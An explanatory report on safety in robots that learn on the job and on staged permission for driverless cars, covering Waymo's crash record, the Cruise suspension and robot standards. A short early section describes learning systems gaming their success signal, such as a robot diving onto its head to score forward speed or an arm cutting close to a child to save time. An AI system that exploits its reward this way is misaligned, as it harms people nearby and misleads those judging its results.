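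Luo and colleagues also gave the arm a low-level controller that was safe enough for the learning program to try random actions. They trained the robot on delicate computer parts without damaging them, and the assembled computer started up. This is good evidence that gentle control can protect equipment during learning, but weaker evidence that it can protect people, who may put their hands in the way.

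A robot also misses most rare hazards during practice. In two and a half hours, it can make 300 attempts of 30 seconds each. If a child reaches for the robot's cup once in 10,000 tasks, there is only a 3% chance of this happening in 300 attempts. In 800,000 attempts, it would happen about 80 times. As robots learn from fewer attempts, they encounter fewer unusual events in training, so people have to stage those events.

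Amin and colleagues deliberately caused a harmless mistake by laying out a T-shirt so that the robot often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot folded it correctly 97% of the time. This shows that practice can remove most of a known fault fairly quickly. But the same approach would be unacceptable for a fault such as cutting someone, because 1,200 attempts would be far too many and a 3% failure rate far too high.

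### What the success signal leaves out

A learning program improves what its success signal measures. The grasping robots checked whether they had picked something up, so crushing a paper cup could count as a success. Smith and colleagues first rewarded their robot for moving forwards relative to its own body, and it learned to dive onto its head, because a falling robot moves quickly in the direction its head is pointing. They fixed this by measuring speed along the ground.

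The reward for the Physical Intelligence robots encourages speed. Each step subtracts one point, and a failed attempt subtracts many more. If an arm can save two seconds by passing close to a child's face, it gets a better score unless someone marks the attempt as a failure. The people who judged the espresso task counted dropped equipment and spilled coffee as failures. But a near miss leaves no such evidence, and a judge who looks only at the finished drink will not know about it.

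Moving faster can make contact more dangerous. Luo and colleagues' policies completed tasks in 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.6 seconds for imitation. If the whole gain came from moving faster along the same path, the robot's kinetic energy would be about three times as high. Some of the time saved probably came from less hesitation and more direct movements, but a tester would still have to measure the speed again, because the success rate does not show whether contact has become more dangerous.

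A budget for force or closeness to people would catch some harms, but not those that appear later, such as food poisoning from a badly washed chopping board.

### Worn parts and forgotten skills

The grasping robots' fingers wore down unevenly over the two months, which made the data more varied. The robots could correct for small differences by watching their own movements. A version that chose a grasp from one picture and did not adjust as it moved failed two to three times as often. But Levine and colleagues did not expect their policy to transfer easily to a very different robot, or from flat surfaces to shelves.

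Learning can also hide wear. Suppose a motor weakens and the policy gradually learns to send it stronger commands. The robot's success rate stays the same, so nobody notices until the motor fails while lifting a pan. If a technician replaces the motor before then, the policy may keep sending the stronger commands, and the arm will move with too much force. *Physical AI* includes a section on learning from operation without concealing hardware drift. One simple precaution is to have the robot repeat a fixed test movement every day, using a controller that doesn't learn, and record how its motors respond.

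The robot may also forget skills it has already learned. A neural network stores many skills in the same numbers, so training it on a new task can change the numbers that an old skill depends on. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting. If a robot trains for a month on clearing tables in an empty room, it may lose its habit of slowing down near people, because nothing in that month's training reinforced it.

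One remedy is to keep old examples in the training data. Luo and colleagues' program drew half of each batch from demonstrations and corrections. Amin and colleagues began each round of training from the original pretrained model, using all the data they had collected for the task, because this helped keep the policy from drifting over several rounds. Both methods help preserve skills that appear in the data, but neither guarantees that a robot will keep cautious habits that the data doesn't include.

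Smith and colleagues trained their robot separately on each surface, so their results don't show whether a robot that learns to walk on mulch can still walk on the lawn. A maker who wants a robot to do both should repeat the lawn test after the mulch training, along with the safety tests required after any update.

Robots that learn at work could share their experience, which would expose each policy to more kitchens and more rare events. Levine and colleagues thought this would provide the best possible training data. But sharing can spread mistakes. Kolhar (2026), in *We know how to build smarter robots*, warns that one compromised robot could send manipulated updates to a whole fleet. Kolhar, a test engineer at the humanoid maker Figure AI writing in a personal capacity, recommends checking each update before combining it with the others. Families who own the robots would also be taking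 part in an experiment, and they should know which movements their robot is still learning.

### Failing in a simulator first

Simulation avoids many of these problems. A simulated robot can fall without breaking, and a program can reset it instantly. Smith and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned to solve a Rubik's cube with 13,000 years of simulated experience, and a walking policy that gathered about four and a half months of experience in a day. In their own simulator, they found that a controller with too little damping made the robot unstable, so they did not have to discover this on a real robot.

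The simulation-to-reality gap appeared in their work too. The standing pose they had used in the simulator led to more failures on the real robot, so they changed it. The real robot's estimate of its own speed was also consistently too low, but it still learned to walk. Engineers can prepare a policy for such differences by randomly varying properties like friction and weight in the simulator, but this only covers the properties they think to vary.

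After training in simulation, a household robot still needs physical tests of how hard it presses, how far it slides when it brakes and how quickly it reacts to a camera image. It also needs tests with wet, soft and slippery objects, which are hard to simulate accurately. People are even harder to simulate, because a simulated grandparent may not grab the robot's arm for support as a real one would.

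Simulation is still very useful for rejecting bad policies. If a policy repeatedly hits a simulated child, the maker can reject it without testing it near a real one. If a policy never hits the child in simulation, the maker has a reason to start physical tests, with the force limits on and people out of reach.

### Does touch require physical practice?

Some developers think simulation can't teach robots enough. The blogger geohot, who was recruiting for the driving-software company comma.ai, asked whether a simulator would include gravel, snow and a banana peel, and concluded that robots have to learn on the device. Stefik similarly thinks that service robots need to learn by acting and experimenting in the world, much as people do from early childhood. To feed someone a strawberry, for example, a robot has to judge how hard to push the fork, what to do if the berry squashes, and whether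 the person is about to cough.

The argument for physical practice is strongest for tasks that involve contact. When a robot inserts a memory card, slightly too much force tilts the card in the gripper, and too little leaves it half inserted. Imitating human demonstrations and corrections produced a 29% success rate, while an hour and a half of trial and error produced 100%. The robot evidently learned something from its own contacts that it could not learn by copying. However, the researchers didn't compare physical practice with practice in a good simulator, so the result doesn't show that physical practice is necessary.

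The simulated experience used to train the Rubik's cube hand and many walking robots included a great deal of contact, and it transferred to real machines. Geohot says comma plans to train a decent driving policy in simulation before letting it learn from the real world. He adds that some bad states are much worse than others, and that real-world resets can be expensive.

Simulation can probably teach most of a movement, but refining the touch seems to need physical practice. Even if that takes a lot of practice, it doesn't have to involve a person at first. A robot can learn to spear strawberries by squashing several hundred of them on a plate. It can then practise bringing the fork to a dummy's mouth, with a sensor where the teeth would be. By the time it feeds a person, it should have little left to learn about force, and a fixed limit should prevent it from pushing hard.

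### Which mistakes to allow

A robot can reasonably learn from a mistake if the damage is cheap to repair, the robot can detect what went wrong, and the mistake happens often enough to learn from. Dropping a plastic cup meets these conditions. Breaking a glass meets them in a laboratory, but perhaps not in a home where someone walks barefoot.

Engineers have to prevent other harms before practice begins, including serious burns, cuts, crushed fingers and falls caused by the robot. Even one is too many, and the robot would need several to learn much from them. Kolhar argues that developers should agree on what "safe exploration" means for their robot before testing, and specify what its policy must never do, regardless of what the robot learns. A force limit, a guard over a blade or a locked door can enforce some of these rules.

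A single risk score can hide severe harms, as a budget for average harm can. Kolhar criticizes a common method that rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three numbers. A catastrophic failure that is rare and easy to detect scores 10 × 1 × 1 = 10. A trivial failure that is rare and hard to detect also scores 10 (1 × 1 × 10). A team that used this score to decide what a robot may learn by trial and error could treat a stabbing like a scratched plate. It would be better to separate the severe harms first and use the score only for the rest.

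Many dangerous tasks have a harmless version that the robot can practise first. To learn to carry hot oil, it can start with cold water in the same pan and spill as much as it needs to. Oil flows differently from water, so the robot should practise with cold oil next. When it first carries hot oil, the pan should have a lid on and nobody should be in the kitchen.

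## Staged permission for driverless cars and working robots

Driverless cars have the longest public record of staged permission. In California, a company must test its cars with a driver and then without one before it may deploy them commercially without drivers, and the state can return it to an earlier stage. Robots in warehouses, hospitals and homes have no equivalent system. Their makers largely decide when a robot may work closer to people, and tend to publish how much work the robots have done rather than how often they have hit someone.

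### California's three permits

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026, and summarized them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company needs a separate permit for each step, and two of the permits require a minimum distance:

| Permit | Miles a car needs first | Miles a heavy truck needs first |
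|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | None | None |
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 with a driver | 500,000 with a driver |
| Driverless commercial deployment | Another 50,000 without a driver | Another 500,000 without a driver |

Vehicles with a top speed of 25 miles per hour or less need to drive only 10,000 miles at each step. Truck companies can drive up to 400,000 of each 500,000 miles in other states if they send California the same reports.

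The test miles must cover the whole operational design domain, which California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as the conditions a system is designed for, such as certain roads, weather and times of day. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the manufacturer must also certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside those conditions. This is a strong way to enforce the limit because it doesn't rely on the car's passengers or owner to respect it.

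A company also has to submit a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the vehicle does not pose an unreasonable risk. The DMV can bring in outside experts to review it. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, points out that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk", which leaves the DMV a lot of discretion. Companies that run robotaxis must also meet separate requirements from the California Public Utilities Commission.

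Most states don't stage permission as California does. At least 26 have less prescriptive rules, according to FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?*. California only recently opened its sequence to heavy trucks. Popa (2026) reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that Aurora and Kodiak received the first truck-testing permits in August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed.

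### How much 50,000 miles can tell the state

Twenty cars that each drive 100 miles a day would cover 50,000 miles in 25 days, which is very little driving by the standards of crash statistics. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same places. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the human rate as 4.06 crashes per million miles, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police.

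At that rate, an average human driver has an 82% chance of covering 50,000 miles without a crash. A car that crashed twice as often would have a 67% chance, and one that crashed five times as often, 36%. A crash-free record, which California doesn't require, would therefore do little to distinguish a good car from a bad one.

The test miles are more useful for finding common problems. Applicants have to report hard braking and collisions. They also have to report each time a driver took over because of a system failure or, in driverless testing, each time a car got stuck. A car that needs rescuing every 1,000 miles will probably need rescuing about 50 times in 50,000 miles, which gives the DMV plenty of evidence. For rare crashes, the DMV has to rely mainly on the safety case, much as the confidence calculations for a household robot depended on what people believed before its trial.

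### Changes that require more miles

A company with a deployment permit must apply for an amendment before it makes any of seven changes:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a new geographic area
- a maximum speed more than 15 miles per hour above the permitted one
- removal of a restriction, such as one on bad weather
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

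Each application requires an updated safety case and another 25,000 test miles for a car, or 250,000 for a heavy truck. This roughly follows the principle that a new body or setting needs its own evidence. But at the human crash rate above, we would expect only one crash in ten 25,000-mile tests, so the extra miles provide little evidence of how often a car will crash in its new area.

The speed threshold is also generous. A company could raise a car's maximum speed from a permitted 25 miles per hour to 40 without an amendment, which would multiply the car's kinetic energy at top speed by about 2.6. But it can't get past the threshold through a series of smaller increases, because the DMV measures the total increase from the speed on the permit.

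New driving software isn't on the list, so a company could replace the neural network that drives its cars without any more test miles, but would need 25,000 test miles to add Sunday service. One good reason to treat updates leniently is that a company that finds a dangerous fault should fix it at once, and the rules require manufacturers to certify that they will make updates needed for safety. However, unless the DMV asks, the rules leave the company to decide whether a new version is as safe as the old one.

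### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, publishes by far the most useful record. Waymo says its cars had driven about 271 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat by June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and counts its own crashes regardless of who was at fault. The last column below is calculated from the two columns before it.

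| Outcome | Fewer than the human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate number of Waymo crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 841 | 82% | 185 |
| Airbag deployment | 357 | 82% | 78 |
| Serious injury or death | 55 | 95% | 3 |

These are company figures. The large reduction in serious crashes is based on about three events. Allowing only for chance in that number, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

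Waymo's record is still too short to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. RAND calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they match the American death rate in 2013. Waymo has just about driven that far, but at least one person has died in a crash involving one of its cars. The Arizona news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes how a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and was then hit by another driver, who fled. It is hard to see how the Waymo car could have prevented this, but the death still counts in a comparison that ignores fault. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

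#### Other comparisons

Waymo's researchers have published a more detailed comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Kusano and colleagues divided crashes over 56.7 million miles into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* puts that reduction at 96%, compared with 92% for crashes with pedestrians and 82% for crashes with cyclists and motorcyclists. An earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles found an 80% reduction in injury crashes but only a 55% reduction in police-reported crashes.

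Insurance claims are a useful check because they depend on who was liable. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with drivers of new cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer cars explain only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

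The best independent evidence is the IIHS study, which covered about 50 million Waymo miles. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Driverless-car companies have to report tiny bumps that ordinary drivers ignore, so the researchers read the reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have told the police about. Only 22% of 736 reports from automated vehicles met that standard.

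This judgement affects the result, but probably not enough to reverse it. Waymo's rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles implies about 64 qualifying crashes, while the human drivers' rate would imply about 203 over the same distance.

#### How far the results extend

Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers varied by city. It was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, although the sample there was small. These differences support granting permission separately for each place, since someone who had seen only the Phoenix figure would have overestimated the cars' safety in San Francisco.

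Waymo uses a human benchmark for surface streets, so its headline comparison doesn't show how its cars perform on freeways. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also noted that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The average human driver is not a very demanding standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. A careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi would want it compared with careful drivers.

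Waymo's record doesn't show that California's gates made its cars safe, either. The company has driven more miles in Phoenix than anywhere else, and Arizona has no comparable mileage requirement. But Waymo went through its own stages there, and Phoenix may be easier to drive in, so to measure the effect of compulsory gates, we would need to compare similar companies with and without them.

Waymo has also narrowed its own permissions. In May 2026 it stopped using freeways in Phoenix and other cities while it fixed how its cars handled construction sites. Federal crash data contained no Phoenix incident of this kind. This is a good example of demotion, because the company acted on a known weakness before anyone in Phoenix got hurt. But outsiders can't count on a company to always do this.

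### The Cruise suspension

In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. A week later, one of Cruise's cars collided with a fire engine on an emergency call. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while officials investigated, and Cruise agreed.

On 2 October, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The driverless car braked, but it hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to about 7 miles per hour, and stopped with her underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

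Pulling over after a minor crash is usually safe. It was dangerous here because the software did not register that a person was under the car. A household robot's fallback procedure could fail in the same way. If a robot withdraws its arm whenever it detects a collision, it may pull someone's sleeve or hair along with it.

Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the staff showed video only up to the first stop and did not mention the dragging. Cruise maintained that it had played the full video. The DMV heard about the dragging from another agency and received the complete recording on 13 October.

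On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing with immediate effect, because it considered the cars unsafe and said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver, so the suspension effectively returned the company to the first stage.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to show the full video but that internet problems had probably interfered. Staff had relied on the video to show the dragging and had not described it aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had intended to deceive them. In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to the federal road-safety agency and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi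 business the following month.

Demotion took the driverless cars off the streets, but only 22 days after the crash. For most of that time, other Cruise cars with the same fault were carrying passengers. The delay was largely due to missing information. An automatic rule, such as the revocation that LEA prescribes after an injury needing treatment, would have removed the cars sooner, but only if someone had reported the injury and attributed it to the car.

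#### Restrictions and reinstatement now

The 2026 rules allow the DMV to stop short of suspension and instead reduce a company's fleet, area or hours, or require a driver in the car. The DMV can act immediately against a deployment permit on any of nine grounds, including an imminent hazard, misrepresented safety information and an open federal recall of the driving system. It must give 30 days' notice before acting on other grounds, such as a company's failure to answer a request for information.

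Cars must also record sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision. Those data would have covered the Cruise car's approach to the woman, but not the dragging afterwards. The DMV can ask for more information about any crash, but its officials first have to suspect that something is missing.

To get its permission back, a company has to satisfy the DMV that it has dealt with the problem, but the rules don't require it to drive any particular distance first. That may be reasonable for a simple fault, such as the wrong response to a flat tyre. After a failure like Cruise's, the DMV would be wise to ask for a new period of supervised driving, because a company's description of a repair is weaker evidence than tests of the repaired car.

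### Robots in warehouses, hospitals and homes

Digit, a two-legged robot from the American company Agility Robotics, carries plastic containers in warehouses. It began commercial work in 2024 at a site in Georgia that the logistics company GXO operates. Under Agility's plan, which resembles California's sequence, Digit starts in a work cell separated from people, would then share space with them, and could eventually work in close contact with them.

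In November 2025 Agility announced that Digit had moved more than 100,000 containers at the Georgia site. The company's figure is good evidence that the robot can do useful work for a long time. If no containers had fallen, it would also support a drop rate below about 1 in 33,000. But it is almost no evidence of how safe Digit is next to a person, because the work cell keeps people away. Operating hours have the same limitation, since a robot could run for 10,000 hours behind a barrier without ever having to detect a human hand.

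Agility can't move Digit from the first stage to the second just by counting hours worked in the first. It also needs to test how Digit falls and what it does when someone steps in front of it. After those tests, Agility could begin counting hours near trained workers.

Diligent Robotics' Moxi, a wheeled robot with one arm, has more relevant experience because it carries medicines and laboratory samples along hospital corridors. The company counts more than a million deliveries. Some of these must have involved patients with walking frames, people in a hurry and doors opening suddenly. But a delivery count includes trips on which the robot bumped into someone or a nurse had to move it out of the way. To judge Moxi's safety, a hospital would need to know how often such events happened and how many hours the robot spent near people.

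Home robots have the shortest record. The Norwegian-American company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid for household chores, in October 2025. When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried it, a person in a headset was controlling it remotely, and she did not see it do anything autonomously. 1X planned to use such operators for chores NEO had not yet learned, and said the robot would not handle anything hot, heavy or sharp.

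Those limits are sensible and directly address the most serious kitchen hazards. Remote operation is also a reasonable first stage, similar to the lowest autonomy level in LEA. But a safe month under remote control is mostly evidence about the operator and the robot's hardware, so when 1X gives a chore to the learned policy, that policy needs its own safety record.

### Deaths and injuries near industrial robots

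Industrial robots have been in use for decades, and some have killed people. Larry Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, identified 41 robot-related deaths at American workplaces between 1992 and 2017. Most involved robots that were fixed in place and struck a worker while moving under their own power, and many happened during maintenance.

A death in South Korea in November 2023 followed this pattern. A robot arm that lifted boxes of peppers at a vegetable-packing plant grabbed a technician who was checking the robot's sensor and crushed him against a conveyor belt.

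These cases show a weakness in the separated stage that would not appear in a record of normal operation. A barrier protects people only while they are outside it, and someone eventually has to go in to clean, repair or inspect the robot. Before counting 10,000 safe hours in a work cell towards the next stage, warehouse managers should check how many of those hours had a person inside the cell.

We can't calculate an accident rate from the 41 deaths because we don't know how many hours people spent within reach of the robots. The deaths are also a poor guide to the risks of humanoids, which are usually lighter than factory arms but can walk and fall over. They are mainly useful for showing which situations to test.

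### Rules for a new arm, tool or policy

The makers and users of these machines have to assess and reduce hazards, then reassess them when something important changes. There is no mileage rule for these machines.

#### ISO 10218

In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots. One part covers the robot, and the other covers the finished application, including the gripper, the object it carries and the surroundings. The new edition refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots, because the danger depends partly on what the arm is holding.

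Under this approach, an engineer who gives a robot a new tool has to reassess the application and may have to measure contact forces again. The engineer doesn't have to show that the robot worked safely with its previous tool, which would be little evidence of safety if the new tool were a knife. But an assessor who relies only on force tests may not learn how often the robot loses track of a person, which an operating record could show.

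ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, so it does not apply to a robot that clears a family's table. A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots.

#### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Cutting the power reliably stops dangerous movement in most industrial robots, but it may make a balancing robot fall over. If the robot weighs 60 kilograms and its centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres, the fall releases about 470 joules, compared with the 2.5 joules carried by the 20-kilogram wheeled base at half a metre per second.

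In 2025 engineers from several companies, including Agility, were drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that have to keep themselves balanced. Until it is finished, buyers of these robots have less guidance than buyers of fixed arms. They should be suspicious of a safety file that describes the emergency stop as a safe state without explaining where the robot falls.

#### The EU Machinery Regulation

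The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and it is stricter than a standard because it is law. It covers changes to a machine after sale under the heading of "substantial modification". A change counts, whether physical or digital, if it meets three conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It makes new protective measures necessary, such as extra guards or steps to keep the machine stable.

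Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties, including a new assessment. A care home that bolted another company's arm to its delivery robot would probably take on these duties, because the arm can trap people and makes the robot easier to tip over. A family that did the same to its own robot would not, because the Regulation exempts private individuals who modify a machine for their own use. The exemption spares hobbyists a lot of paperwork, but it also means nobody is legally required to reassess the modified robot in the home, where a child is most likely to encounter it.

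Adding an arm that the original manufacturer planned and sold as an accessory would not be a substantial modification, because the manufacturer should already have assessed the robot with the arm attached. The same applies to planned software updates, so a manufacturer that intends to widen a robot's abilities after sale has to consider the later stages at the start.

The Regulation also requires an independent body to assess any machine learning system with self-evolving behaviour that performs a safety function, such as deciding when to stop for a person. A learned policy that decides only how to fold a towel does not need this assessment if a separate, fixed system keeps people safe. This gives makers a practical reason to put fixed limits on what the learned policy can do.

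Machines with software-based safety systems must keep a log of safety-software versions for five years and data about safety decisions for one year. An investigator could use these logs to find out which version was running when a robot hurt someone, and a maker could use them to help assemble a record of safe work. But neither the Regulation nor ISO 10218 requires such a record before a robot gets a new arm or more independence. California's mileage minimums are therefore unusual, though they are too small to provide much evidence about serious crashes.

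### Reading a fleet's record

#### Software updates

A large fleet can check an update much faster than a single machine, but only for common accidents. Waymo had reported 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025 and added about 100 million in the first half of 2026, or about 17 million a month. At its average rate, that would mean about 11 injury crashes a month. If an update doubled the rate, there would be about 23, and Waymo would probably notice within weeks.

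Serious crashes are too rare to show quickly whether a software update has made driverless cars more dangerous. At the average rate, Waymo's fleet would have about one every five or six months. If an update doubled that rate, there would still be a 70% chance of no serious crashes in the first month. Waymo's 271 million miles are therefore better evidence for the company's methods than for any particular version of its software. To judge a new version, engineers also have to look at near misses and simulations.

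#### Remote help

A driverless car may still have a person helping it remotely. California distinguishes between a remote driver, who steers or brakes, and a remote assistant, who advises the car when it meets something it can't handle. A fleet's crash record measures the cars and these people together. If a company halved its number of assistants, the old record might no longer apply, even though the cars were the same.

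Companies testing driverless cars must now report each month when a car became immobilized, how long it was stopped, who moved it, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on railway tracks. This is an improvement, because a car that blocks an ambulance can cause a death without affecting the crash rate. But the immobilization report leaves out the times when a remote assistant's advice kept the car moving, and those would show how much the car depends on help.

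#### Missing denominators

An accident count means little without the distance or time it covers. The IIHS researchers could calculate a driverless crash rate for Waymo only because it volunteers its mileage, which federal rules don't require companies to disclose. California's new monthly mileage reports should help researchers calculate such rates.

Robot makers tend to publish the number of deliveries made or containers handled, but not the number of contacts with people, so readers can't calculate a contact rate. Operating hours may also be a poor denominator for that rate, since a robot that stands still for 20 hours a day can accumulate hours without taking any risk.

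Suppose a maker has 1,000 robots in homes, each active for two hours a day. Together they would work 730,000 hours in a year. If nobody suffered a serious injury in that time, the 95% upper limit on the serious injury rate would be one in about 243,000 hours, or one every 333 years for a single household. But if remote operators had controlled the robots for 80% of that time, the learned policy would have only 146,000 hours, and the upper limit would be one injury every 67 years per household. If the operators had also taken over whenever a child came into the room, the record would contain no evidence about how the policy behaves around children.
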